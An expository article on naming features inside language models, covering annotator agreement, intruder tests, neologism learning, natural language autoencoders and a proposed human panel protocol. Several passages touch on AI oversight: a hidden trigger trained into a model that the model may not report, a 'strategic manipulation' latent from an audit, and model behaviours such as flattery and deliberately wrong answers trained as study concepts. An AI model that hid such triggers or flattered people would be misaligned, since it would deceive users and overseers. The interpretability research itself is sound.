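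In the study by Jin and colleagues, three annotators saw texts that activate a latent, with the activating words marked, and each wrote a one-sentence explanation of up to 30 words. They then used their own explanations to predict which of 15 new excerpts would activate the latent. Each annotator did this for 30 latents, making 450 predictions. On average, 97.3% of these matched the predictions of the language model GPT-5-mini.

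The rarity of yes answers can't by itself explain the 97.3% match. Even if only one excerpt in ten had been a yes, that match would correspond to a kappa of about 0.85. But the excerpts were probably easy to tell apart. In the example Jin and colleagues print, the latent fires on words for round shapes, and the other excerpts are about topics such as Facebook and stock trading. People could do well on these with a vague explanation.

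The researchers also scored each latent's interpretability by the accuracy of the predictions, and compared the scores from human and model predictions. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators. This is lower than the match rate might suggest, probably because most latents scored near the top, so the scores varied little.

Jin and colleagues don't report how often their three annotators agreed with each other. If all three judged the same excerpts, any two of them must have agreed at least 94% of the time. For example, one annotator differed from the model on 2.2% of predictions and another on 3.3%. Whenever those two gave different yes-or-no answers, one of them must have differed from the model, so they can have disagreed on at most 5.5% of predictions. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs.

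Each annotator used their own explanation, and the researchers didn't compare the wording. One might have written "round things" and another "circular shapes in descriptions of objects", and their predictions could still have matched. Matching predictions would be a hopeful sign for teaching a concept, but they wouldn't show whether the annotators would choose the same name for it. Neither study had one person apply another person's label, which a shared vocabulary requires.

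### Agreement without shared words

People can make the same distinctions but describe them differently, and the ordinary measures of panel performance can't detect this. According to ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021), ISO 11132 doesn't apply to methods where panelists have no common list of terms.

In free-choice profiling, a method that dates from the 1980s, each taster invents a private list of words and scores every sample on each of them. The tasters don't have to agree on what the words mean, as long as each person uses their own consistently. A calculation called generalized Procrustes analysis then compares the tasters' patterns of scores.

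Each person's scores place the samples on a map, with one dimension for each word. The calculation centers these maps, then rotates, reflects and resizes them to bring them as close together as possible:

$$\min \sum_i \lVert c_i X_i R_i - Y \rVert^2$$

Here $X_i$ is person $i$'s table of centered scores, $R_i$ is a rotation or reflection, $c_i$ is a scaling factor, and $Y$ is the average of the adjusted maps. The total size of the maps stays fixed, because otherwise shrinking every map to a point would give a perfect fit. The adjustments preserve the relative distances between samples on each map.

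Suppose two readers score four texts, and the table shows how far each score is from that reader's average for the word:

| Text | A: "reversal" | A: "formal" | B: "letdown" | B: "stiff" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

None of B's words has the same scores as either of A's. But the distance between any two texts is the same on both maps. Texts 1 and 2, for example, are about 2.24 units apart on each. Rotating B's map by about 53 degrees makes it match A's exactly. The readers see the same differences among the texts but divide them between words differently.

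A panel could use this before choosing a name. If one direction on the combined map followed the feature's activation, readers would be noticing the distinction even though they had no common word for it. Rotation can make unrelated scores look similar, especially with few texts and many words, so researchers should shuffle each reader's texts many times and check that the real scores fit together much better than the shuffled ones. Someone would still have to work out what the shared direction means.

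Intruder tests don't require anyone to describe a latent in words. Researchers first used them to evaluate groups of words that a computer had sorted into topics, by asking people to find the word that didn't belong. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) adapted the test to latents. A judge sees five excerpts of 32 tokens each and has to pick the intruder. Four excerpts activate the latent at a similar strength, and the intruder activates only other latents. The activating tokens are marked in the four excerpts, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. A random guess is right 20% of the time.

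On 105 latents from a small language model, people were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. People usually did better than Claude, so Claude wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people couldn't see.

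This test is useful for naming because it can separate latents people can't recognize from latents they recognize but can't describe. Readers who reliably found the intruder but wrote poor labels would lack a word for the latent. If they couldn't find the intruder, a new word would probably not help until they had learned more about the latent.

The human scores have limits. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves, and they know far more about latents than most readers. They saw only 10 to 20 sets of excerpts per latent on average, so individual scores are rough. They also don't report how often two people chose the same excerpt. Two judges could find the intruder for different reasons, one because the other four excerpts mention coffee and one because they contain the letters "coff". Replacing the intruder with text that activates a neighboring latent would make the test harder and more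 informative.

In another version of the test, all five excerpts activated the latent, but the intruder did so at a different strength. The language model Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time, but it found a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If people have the same difficulty judging strength, a 15-point scale may be too fine for many features, and a panel might do better with "absent", "weak" and "strong".

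### Why agreement isn't correctness

Readers can agree perfectly with one another and still be wrong about a latent. For example, a panel might learn the label "coffee" for the latent that fires on "coff". The panel judges 100 texts, of which 40 mention a coffee shop, 10 mention espresso without the word "coffee", 10 mention a coffin and 40 contain none of these. Every reader answers yes to the coffee shops and the espresso and no to everything else, so kappa between any two readers is 1. But the latent fires on the coffins and not on the espresso, so every reader is wrong about 20 texts, and kappa between any reader and the latent is 0.60. The test would not have detected the error without those 20 texts.

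A larger panel wouldn't help, because averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person but keeps those that people share. The Spearman-Brown formula also counts a shared error as reliability. If a hundred English speakers all think of the drink, their combined answer will be very stable but wrong. Adding a language model as another judge may not help either, because it learned from human writing and could have the same habits of interpretation. Intruder tests could help researchers look for shared errors, since several judges who keep choosing the same wrong excerpt are probably following the same misleading cue.

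Discussion and training can also create agreement that has little to do with the feature, for example if panelists memorize the answers to the training texts. Researchers should therefore measure agreement on texts not used in training, before panelists discuss them. They should also compare each panelist's answers with the feature's activations, as well as with the other panelists' answers.

Readers may agree with one another and predict every activation correctly while using a label, such as "plural nouns", that fits many features. The test texts should therefore include some that activate neighboring features but not the one being named, as in discrimination scoring.

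## Teaching a model a new word and asking what it means

People can learn a new term from reference texts and training. Researchers can also teach a new word to a language model, using a method called neologism learning, and then ask the model in plain English what the word means. If the answers were reliable, they would help a panel describe an unfamiliar feature.

### Training one embedding

Neologism learning adds one new embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token as it enters the network, and leaves the rest of the model alone:

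1. Add a token, such as "~short", to the vocabulary. Its embedding starts as a copy of some neutral word's.
2. Freeze every other number in the model.
3. Take ordinary questions and add a request that uses the new word, such as "Give me a ~short answer."
4. For each question, collect a preferred response that shows the concept and a rejected response that doesn't. The rejected response is often the model's usual answer.
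5. Adjust the new embedding until the model favors the preferred responses.
6. Use the word in other prompts, like any other word.

A prompt without the new word gets exactly the treatment it would have had before. In symbols, training looks for the embedding $E_w$ of the new word $w$ that makes the average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

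Here $x$ is a prompt containing the new word, $y_c$ is the preferred ("chosen") response and $y_r$ is the rejected one. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, give a loss that can be written as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta_c\big)$$

where $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ are the changes since the start of training in the log-probabilities of the two responses, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.2. The loss starts at 1.39. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the loss falls to 0.18. The left term alone would be just as small if both responses became less likely, by 5 and 20. The right term penalizes that outcome and keeps the loss at 1.36.

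### Three early words

Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on Gemma models in their paper arguing for new words. Two of their three words conveyed a human concept to the model. One of these replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. On the test questions, Gemma never met the length limits when the prompt used "ensure", but met them much more often when it used the new word.

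The other word was meant to elicit varied answers. Without it, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when told to guess a number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten random guesses would include it 69% of the time. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

The third word, "good$_m$" (the $m$ stands for "machine"), is closer to the problem of naming features because it conveyed a concept from the model to people. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers. The researchers used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. When they asked for "extremely good$_m$" responses, Gemma scored the results at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good$_m$".

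The outputs gave some idea of what Gemma rates highly. A request for an extremely good$_m$ tiramisu recipe produced an effusive, richly worded one, while the opposite request produced a refusal to give any recipe. But the difference in scores was modest, and people had to work out what good$_m$ meant by reading the answers.

### Asking for a definition

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, which they presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, tested whether the model could supply the meaning itself. They trained Gemma-3-4B on seven concepts, with 2,100 examples for each, and tested it on 100 new questions. Their measure is the share of the gap between the model's usual behavior and the training data that a prompt closes:

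$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the prompt} - \text{usual score}}{\text{training-data score} - \text{usual score}}$$

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training data for the "single sentence" concept averaged 1.2. A prompt that brought the average down to 22 would close half the gap.

The researchers then asked Gemma what each new word meant, a method they call self-verbalization. They asked it for synonyms and posed 12 open questions, such as what answers of this kind are like. A second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the replies into one long instruction.

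A model can easily make up a fluent definition, so the researchers checked each one with plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the definition and measured whether the model behaved the same way.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
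| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

A figure above 100% means the answers were more extreme than the training data. The new words worked well except for long answers, and the long descriptions did nearly as well on average.

Some of those descriptions would still mislead a reader. The one for wrong answers scored 127%, but it calls for random words, strings of characters and misspellings, whereas the training data came from an instruction to give factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers. A person who read only the description would form a different concept. Plug-in evaluation doesn't detect this difference because gibberish also gets a high score for wrongness.

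The synonyms may come largely from the word each embedding started as. The embedding for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The embedding for short answers began as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. In these cases, the synonyms probably describe the starting word. Researchers could check by training embeddings for the same concept from several starting words and keeping only the synonyms that recur.

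### The word "lack"

The strangest definition came from an early, informal test in which the researchers trained a word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma's output defined the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. In the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt recalls that the researchers first thought this was a failure.

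They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, which cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and closed 65% of the gap. When asked for a lack answer about tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients as one-word sentences and added "Repeat." The request also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt adds that "lack" matches the curt tone of the new word's answers better than an explicit request for a single sentence does.

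Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues use the term machine-only synonym for such a word, which seems unrelated to the concept to people but reliably produces the same behavior in a model. The name may overstate how foreign "lack" is, since a person could guess that a "lack answer" leaves things out. Both models also come from Google and may have learned the association from similar data. But not every unusual request shortens answers. Asking for a "record" answer left Gemma's average at 42.8 sentences, while asking for a "statement" answer cut it to 7.

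"Detailed," by contrast, is a sensible synonym for a word that produces long answers, but asking Gemma for a detailed answer made its answers slightly shorter than usual. So people can't reliably tell whether a definition will control the model by how sensible it looks. A successful test of one part of a definition is also no reason to believe the rest, since the Greek etymology was false even though one of the synonyms that came with it worked.

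People and models would use the definitions in a shared vocabulary differently. An entry that defined a term as "lack" might help someone write prompts for Gemma, but readers would take it to mean absence. A definition therefore has to pass plug-in evaluation and also help people sort new texts correctly, which must be tested separately.

### What these experiments leave open

People had chosen nearly all of these concepts and could already name them. Besides the seven in the table, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained words for five written descriptions, such as "references to streams and streaming processes". On four of the five, the new word did about as well as the description or better. These results show that a new word can stand for a known concept, which is easier to check than whether it can stand for a concept nobody has.

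The best exception, apart from good$_m$, is a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. People can define this concept with a formula but have no everyday idea of what such answers look like. Gemma produced them 67% of the time when prompted with the new word and 28% of the time when prompted with five examples instead. The word therefore conveyed something that the examples didn't. But the researchers didn't test whether people could learn to recognize such answers by reading some of them.

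A trained word is also less flexible than an ordinary one. For five of the concepts, words trained in a single sentence pattern closed 101% of the gap in that pattern, 75% in other wordings and 52% when a prompt combined two new words. Training on more patterns raised the results to 96% in other wordings and 76% for prompts that combined two new words.

The embedding works only in the model it was trained for, because the same numbers would mean something different in another model, which may also use embeddings of a different length. Researchers using different models could share the spelling "~velm", but they would have to train a new embedding for each model and then check that the embeddings meant the same thing. "Lack" carried over from Gemma to Gemini because it was already a word in both.

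None of these words started from a feature inside the model. To train a word for a feature, researchers could try amplifying the feature while the model writes answers, then using those answers as the preferred responses and normal answers as the rejected ones. They would then need to check that the new word activates the feature, because the model might produce similar text in another way. The word would also capture only what the feature promotes, which can differ from what activates it.

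### Learning a word from its definition

In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) train a new embedding on definitions instead of examples. They collect passages that explain a concept, replace its name with a new token, and adjust the token's embedding so that the model predicts the passages as well as possible. The rest of the model, Llama 3.1 8B, stays frozen.

One test used a teaching technique called "recasting". When a child learning English says "she like reading", the teacher replies with something like "She likes reading. What kind of books does she enjoy?" instead of pointing out the error. Sastre and Rosá tested three versions of the instruction to recast on the model, using 215 answers with mistakes and 91 without.

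| Instruction | Recast a faulty answer | Corrected a faultless answer |
|---|---|---|
| The plain word "recasting" | 17% | 70% |
| The trained token | 62% | 54% |
| The plain word, with all the definitions | 94% | 90% |

The plain word mostly made the model point out errors openly, so an established name was not enough to convey the concept. The definitions worked best on faulty answers, but they also led the model to "correct" nearly everything. With the full definitions, the model's replies included the required follow-up question only 63% of the time, compared with 98% with the token.

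A second test shows a limit of the method. A token trained on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower let the model answer questions about the tower, which it already knew from its original training. A token trained on a 35-page article about an invented "Austral Tower" in Montevideo conveyed only the general idea of a famous tower there, and the model made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the article. Sastre and Rosá conclude that a token can select a concept the model already has but stores new facts poorly.

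This is partly good news for naming features, because a feature is already in the model. But the method starts from definitions written by people, so there would be nothing to train on for a feature that nobody can describe.

### Translating activations into English

Another approach skips the new word and describes activations directly. The most prominent example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build from two adapted copies of a language model. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word's embedding and writes a short text $z$ about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the text and produces an activation $\hat{h}(z)$. Training reduces the average squared difference between the two activations,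 and the usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always producing that average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore had Claude read passages and write, in plain English, what a language model would probably be tracking at the end of each one to predict the next words. They first trained both copies on these accounts, and later penalized the verbalizer for drifting from the accounts' style. To look for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. Reconstruction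 got only slightly worse, so the descriptions probably carry most of their information in their ordinary meaning.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the answer began. This led staff to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In another case, a description suggested that Claude was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

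But many details in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean history, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. However, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behavior. In that paper, training the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description limited the increase in three families of models.

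A deeper objection is to how success is measured. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that accurate reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. The text could identify the activation and still describe it wrongly.

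With the mislabeled coffee latent, for example, suppose a verbalizer always wrote "coffee" for the direction that responds to the letters "coff", and "hot drinks made from beans" for the direction that responds to the drink. The reconstructor could learn both pairings and recover each direction perfectly. A French translation would probably work too, because "café" still differs from the other phrase. In the terms used earlier, both descriptions would succeed as designations, but "coffee" would fail as an interpretation.

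A related system by Chalnev provides some evidence of this gap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that simple classifiers trained on the activations were better at sorting them into categories. Chalnev took the 95.7% figure mainly as a sign that the system could get from an activation to a description and back, not that the descriptions were good.

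Editing a description and steering with the result is a better test, because it checks the words against the model's behavior. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, Claude gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the description captured one of the model's beliefs, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the edit would have the same effect if the description captured a representation of the instructions instead.

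### Describing a single latent

An NLA describes everything in an activation at one point in a text, but a name belongs to a single recurring feature. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the Neuronpedia blog, tried giving the verbalizer an SAE latent's direction instead of a full activation. The resulting description sometimes matched the texts that activate the latent, though they don't know why this works. They also gave the reconstructor the latent's existing label and compared its output with the latent's direction. The scores were almost always very poor, so the reconstructor can't yet judge labels.

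In a 2026 forum post, a researcher extended the idea to two models. The researcher took 45 latents from a Qwen model, on topics such as war, music and cooking, and used a linear map to convert their directions into the activation space of a larger Gemma model. Gemma's verbalizer then described the converted directions, and Qwen's described the originals.

The two descriptions of a latent resembled each other more than they resembled descriptions of other latents. The average difference in cosine similarity was 0.16, or 0.21 when the researcher mixed each converted direction with an average Gemma activation. However, a latent for food and recipes in Qwen became one for preparing mushrooms in Gemma. Descriptions could score well on this test by getting the broad topic right, because the other latents were about different topics. An unfamiliar feature would need a much more precise description,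 and the mushroom description was wrong at that level of detail.

### Whether descriptions replace new words

Researchers need new words even if a model can describe its activations in fluent English. A verbalizer can write a different text each time it runs, and each text can be several hundred tokens long, so two researchers couldn't use these texts to refer to the same feature in conversation. They could use the texts to help write a definition, but they would still have to agree on a short name.

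The verbalizer's fluency is also weak evidence that ordinary concepts fit. It learned its style from Claude's plain-English guesses about what a model would be tracking, so it will probably describe an unfamiliar distinction with the nearest familiar words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't put some of the information in its activations into words. Their example is a hidden trigger that someone has trained into a model, which other methods can detect but the model may be unable to report.

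Comparing a trained word with a description could show whether the description leaves something out. In Park and colleagues' experiments on Mistral 7B, a new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and the English instruction used to create the training data closed 94.8%. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the instruction closed 85.7% and the new word 69.2%. A new word for either concept would therefore be little more than an abbreviation of the instruction. If a new word did much better than every description, the descriptions would probably be missing part of the concept.

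The model's own descriptions aren't enough for this comparison. Researchers created one set of training data by telling a model to use the word "like" as much as possible. The new word for this behavior closed 103% of the gap, while Gemma's long description closed only 32%. The researchers' instruction was already a good English description, but Gemma didn't produce it. People should therefore write their own descriptions before concluding that a feature needs a new word.

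## A panel protocol worked through on one feature

A panel can write those descriptions and then test whether other people can use them. No published study seems to have run a descriptive panel on model features. The closest work is by Liu and colleagues, who had two reviewers rate interpretations that a system had already written. The protocol below is therefore a proposal that combines steps researchers have tested separately. It takes the hypothetical revised-expectation feature from an index number to a finished lexicon entry. Every result for that feature is illustrative.

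### Rules to set before the panel meets

Researchers who choose their pass marks after seeing the results can make almost any term pass, so they should write down the rules first. This trial uses three measures:

- **Agreement:** Krippendorff's alpha among the panelists, with a pass mark of 0.67
- **Accuracy:** kappa between the panelists' answers and the feature's activity, with a pass mark of 0.60
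- **Discrimination:** how well the answers separate the feature's texts from those of its closest neighbor, with a pass mark of 0.75 (guessing gives 0.50)

The threshold for alpha is close to a commonly used one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) treats values below 0.667 as only moderate agreement. The other two thresholds are judgment calls that nobody has tested on features.

| Decision | When it applies |
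|---|---|
| Adopt the term | The panel that wrote the entry reaches all three marks, and so does a second panel that has only read it |
| Revise the term | A panel misses a mark, and the term has had fewer than two revisions |
| Split the term | The feature's texts fall into two groups, and amplifying the feature has a different effect in each |
| Fall back on a familiar word | Readers who see only an ordinary word come within 0.05 of the second panel on discrimination |
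| Keep only the identifier | The feature doesn't recur, has no specific effect on the output, or still fails after two revisions |

If a term qualifies for adoption but a familiar word does nearly as well, the familiar word wins.

### From an index number to a draft

The researchers first find the feature as latent 4,071 in one SAE. They then train four more SAEs with different seeds, and three of these contain a latent that matches the original and the other two in direction, activation and effect. Amplifying the feature also changes how the model ends a story, while adding random directions of the same size does not.

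Pierucci and colleagues recommend finding a possible effect in one set of data and testing it on another. Anyone who searches through many features and outcomes will find some striking link by chance. They also warn that setting an internal variable to zero doesn't always remove what it represents. Zero is a reasonable baseline for an SAE latent, which is inactive on most tokens, but it may not be for a subspace.

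The six panelists are a musician, a lawyer, a programmer and three people with no relevant specialty, two of whom grew up speaking languages other than English. Each studies 40 texts that activate the feature at various strengths, 20 that don't, and some steered output. They work alone and don't see a machine-written label. Their first descriptions are:

- Musician: "the ending goes somewhere else"
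- Lawyer: "an exception swallows the rule"
- Programmer: "a late override"
- The other three: "a letdown", "a trick" and "a twist"

In the discussion, they drop "letdown" because it expresses dislike and "trick" because nobody is deceived in the tax rule. They settle on the name "revised expectation" and the definition "a later event overturns an earlier expectation". The researchers build a reference set, and the panelists train on it with immediate feedback.

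### High agreement on a term that fails

Working separately, the panelists then answer yes or no to each of 60 new texts. Of these, 24 activate the feature, and 12 activate only its closest neighbor, a feature for setbacks such as rain canceling a picnic. Another 12 are other near misses, such as surprises nobody had any expectation about, and the last 12 are unrelated.

The table shows this test alongside two later ones, each with 60 new texts in the same proportions. All the figures are illustrative.

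| | Draft definition | Revised definition | Second panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to the feature's texts | 140 of 144 | 128 of 144 | 122 of 144 |
| Yes to the neighbor's texts | 65 of 72 | 8 of 72 | 14 of 72 |
| Yes to other near misses | 2 of 72 | 3 of 72 | 5 of 72 |
| Yes to unrelated texts | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Texts with one dissenter | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| **Agreement (alpha)** | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
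| **Accuracy (kappa)** | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| **Discrimination** | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

With the draft definition, all six panelists agreed on 51 texts, and on each of the other nine, one person disagreed with the rest. Six people form 15 pairs, and five of those pairs disagree when there is one dissenter. The observed disagreement is therefore $9 \times \tfrac{5}{15} / 60 = 0.05$. Of the 360 answers, 207 were yes and 153 no, so the disagreement expected by chance is $2 \times 207 \times 153 / (360 \times 359) = 0.49$. Alpha is $1 - 0.05/0.49$, or 0.90.

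For discrimination, let $h$ be the share of yes answers to the feature's texts and $f$ the share for the neighbor's texts:

$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{1 + h - f}{2}$$

This is the chance that a panelist favors the right text in a randomly chosen pair, counting a tie as half. Here $h = 140/144 = 0.97$ and $f = 65/72 = 0.90$, so the chance is 0.53.

The panelists share a clear concept, but it fits setbacks as well as it fits the texts that activate the feature. The researchers would have adopted the term if they had tested only for agreement. Accuracy also just passes, because two-thirds of the texts that didn't activate the feature were unrelated texts or other near misses, and the panelists said no to nearly all of those. Under the rules, the panel has to revise the term.

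### The revision

The panelists compare texts they got right with texts they got wrong. A text about a friend who promises to come at six and arrives at seven activates the feature weakly, while one about a picnic canceled by rain doesn't activate it at all, though both events are disappointing. The programmer suggests that the picnic had still been a real plan, whereas the friend's promise turned out to be unreliable. The strong examples fit this idea better. In these, a chord that seemed to prepare an ending turns out to have been leading elsewhere, and a deceptive promise to have never been meant.

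The new definition is "a later part changes what an earlier part turns out to have been". The panelists replace the name "revised expectation", which led all of them to the wrong texts, with the coined word "velm". They retrain with pairs of texts that differ only in whether they fit the definition, then take a new test.

Alpha falls from 0.90 to 0.82, but discrimination rises from 0.53 to 0.89. The panelists now disagree more often because the question is harder, but their answers are much closer to what the feature does. Nearly all of them still get two of the 24 texts wrong. Both are short pieces of code, so the entry records code as a known weakness.

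Six new people, who have had no contact with the first panel, then learn the term from the written entry alone and also reach all three marks. Their discrimination score is 0.83, but the test has only 12 of the neighbor's texts, so the rough 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 0.93. The lower end is below the pass mark, so a real trial should use more of these texts.

A separate group of six readers sees only the word "reinterpretation", the best ordinary candidate. They get no definition or examples because many readers of a research paper will see only a feature's name. Their discrimination score is 0.70, because they also say yes when someone simply changes an opinion about a film. If they had scored 0.78 or above, "reinterpretation" would have replaced "velm".

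The result supports only the weaker claim about human concepts. People had no existing concept that matched the feature, but a sentence of plain English and some examples were enough to teach them one.

### The finished entry

| Field | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Latent 4,071 in the original SAE, with matches in three of four retrained SAEs |
| Name | velm |
| Short gloss | a change in hindsight |
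| Definition | A later part changes what an earlier part turns out to have been. A plan that simply fails doesn't count. |
| References, scored from 0 to 15 | A piece of music prepares its final chord, then moves to a different one: 13<br>A late branch in a program reverses its result: 12<br>An exception changes how a tax rule applies: 8<br>A friend promises to come at six and arrives at seven: 3 |
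| Near misses, all scored 0 | A piece of music prepares its final chord and plays it<br>A stranger walks in without warning<br>Rain cancels a picnic (activates the setbacks feature)<br>The soup was hot, but the bread was cold (activates the contrasts feature) |
| Known effects | Amplified: more endings that change the meaning of an earlier event<br>Ablated: more endings that follow from the opening<br>Random directions of the same size: neither effect |
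| First panel | Alpha 0.82, kappa with the feature 0.84, discrimination 0.89 |
| Second panel | Alpha 0.76, kappa with the feature 0.76, discrimination 0.83 |
| Known weakness | Readers often miss weak examples in computer code |
| Version | 1.0, replacing draft 0.1, "revised expectation" |

A published entry would link to the full texts, the test answers and the steering demonstrations. The gloss is for readers who need a rough idea and won't study the examples. It shouldn't replace the name, because "a change in hindsight" could also describe regretting a purchase.

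### What a panel costs

Chambers and colleagues report that their five coffee panelists produced 110 terms and that training took more than 50 hours. If each panelist had 50 hours, that is 250 person-hours, or about 2.3 per term. At that rate, 100,000 features would take about 230,000 person-hours, or nearly 130 years of full-time work for one person. McCann puts the usual number of SAE features at 100,000 to 10 million per model, and 10 million would take a hundred times as long.

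This estimate assumes that every panelist attended every hour and that a feature is no harder to name than a coffee flavor. It leaves out the researchers' time, the final test on 20 coffees, and the panelists' earlier experience, which came to 120 hours of general training and at least 2,000 hours of tasting per person. Coffee terms also take less time to develop because one cup can illustrate several of them and most of the flavors already had names.

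The velm trial would take far more time per term. A reasonable guess is 12 hours for each of the first six panelists, two for each member of the second panel and one for each reader in the comparison group, or 90 person-hours. That is about 40 times the coffee figure. At that rate, the 230,000 hours would cover around 2,500 features. Panelists would probably get faster with practice, but not by enough to name every feature in a dictionary.

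### Which features deserve a panel

Most features don't need a panel. If a latent fires on cardinal numbers and a machine-written label already identifies them, six people would add little. A panel is worth convening when a feature recurs, affects something people care about, and has labels that different readers apply differently. A quick first check is to run an intruder test and have people write labels independently. If they can find the odd text out but their labels conflict, the feature is a good candidate for a panel.

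The "strategic manipulation" latent in Anthropic's audit is a good candidate for a panel because its label is partly an accusation. A rare feature like this may deserve a panel more than a common one that affects punctuation.

Choosing features by importance is difficult because researchers may not know what an unnamed feature does. They can instead ablate many features and look for those that change a behavior of concern. This would find important features that nobody had thought to search for by name.

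Different users will need different lists. World Coffee Research, which paid for the coffee lexicon, wanted to screen more than 800 varieties. More than 15 experts cut its 110 terms to 11 for that purpose, and stressed that other uses might need other terms. Chambers and colleagues describe how a company could routinely score about 30 terms but let panelists tick any others they notice. A tick for "blueberry" might alert the developer to an Ethiopian coffee in the blend. A safety team could similarly monitor a short list of named features and flag any unnamed feature that fires unusually strongly.

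### Language models as panelists

Language models could judge thousands of texts in the time one person takes to judge a few, and they sometimes agree well with people. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the automated pass-or-fail decisions matched one human reviewer's on 38 of 40 features and the other's on 37. Jin and colleagues found that the choice of model made only a modest difference. When they replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the judge, the two sets of scores correlated above 0.81 for every method tested.

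However, two models may also agree because they make the same mistakes. Kohli measured this with nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer given by most of 100 people counted as correct. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, they are worth about

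$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth $9 / (1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or about 2.2. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. This comparison somewhat favors people because other people set the standard, so a mistake that most humans make wouldn't count as an error.

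More capable models don't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. A mixed group of 11 models, including smaller open-weight ones, was worth 3.8. But the majority vote of the three strong models was still slightly more accurate than the mixed group's (93.3% against 91.5%).

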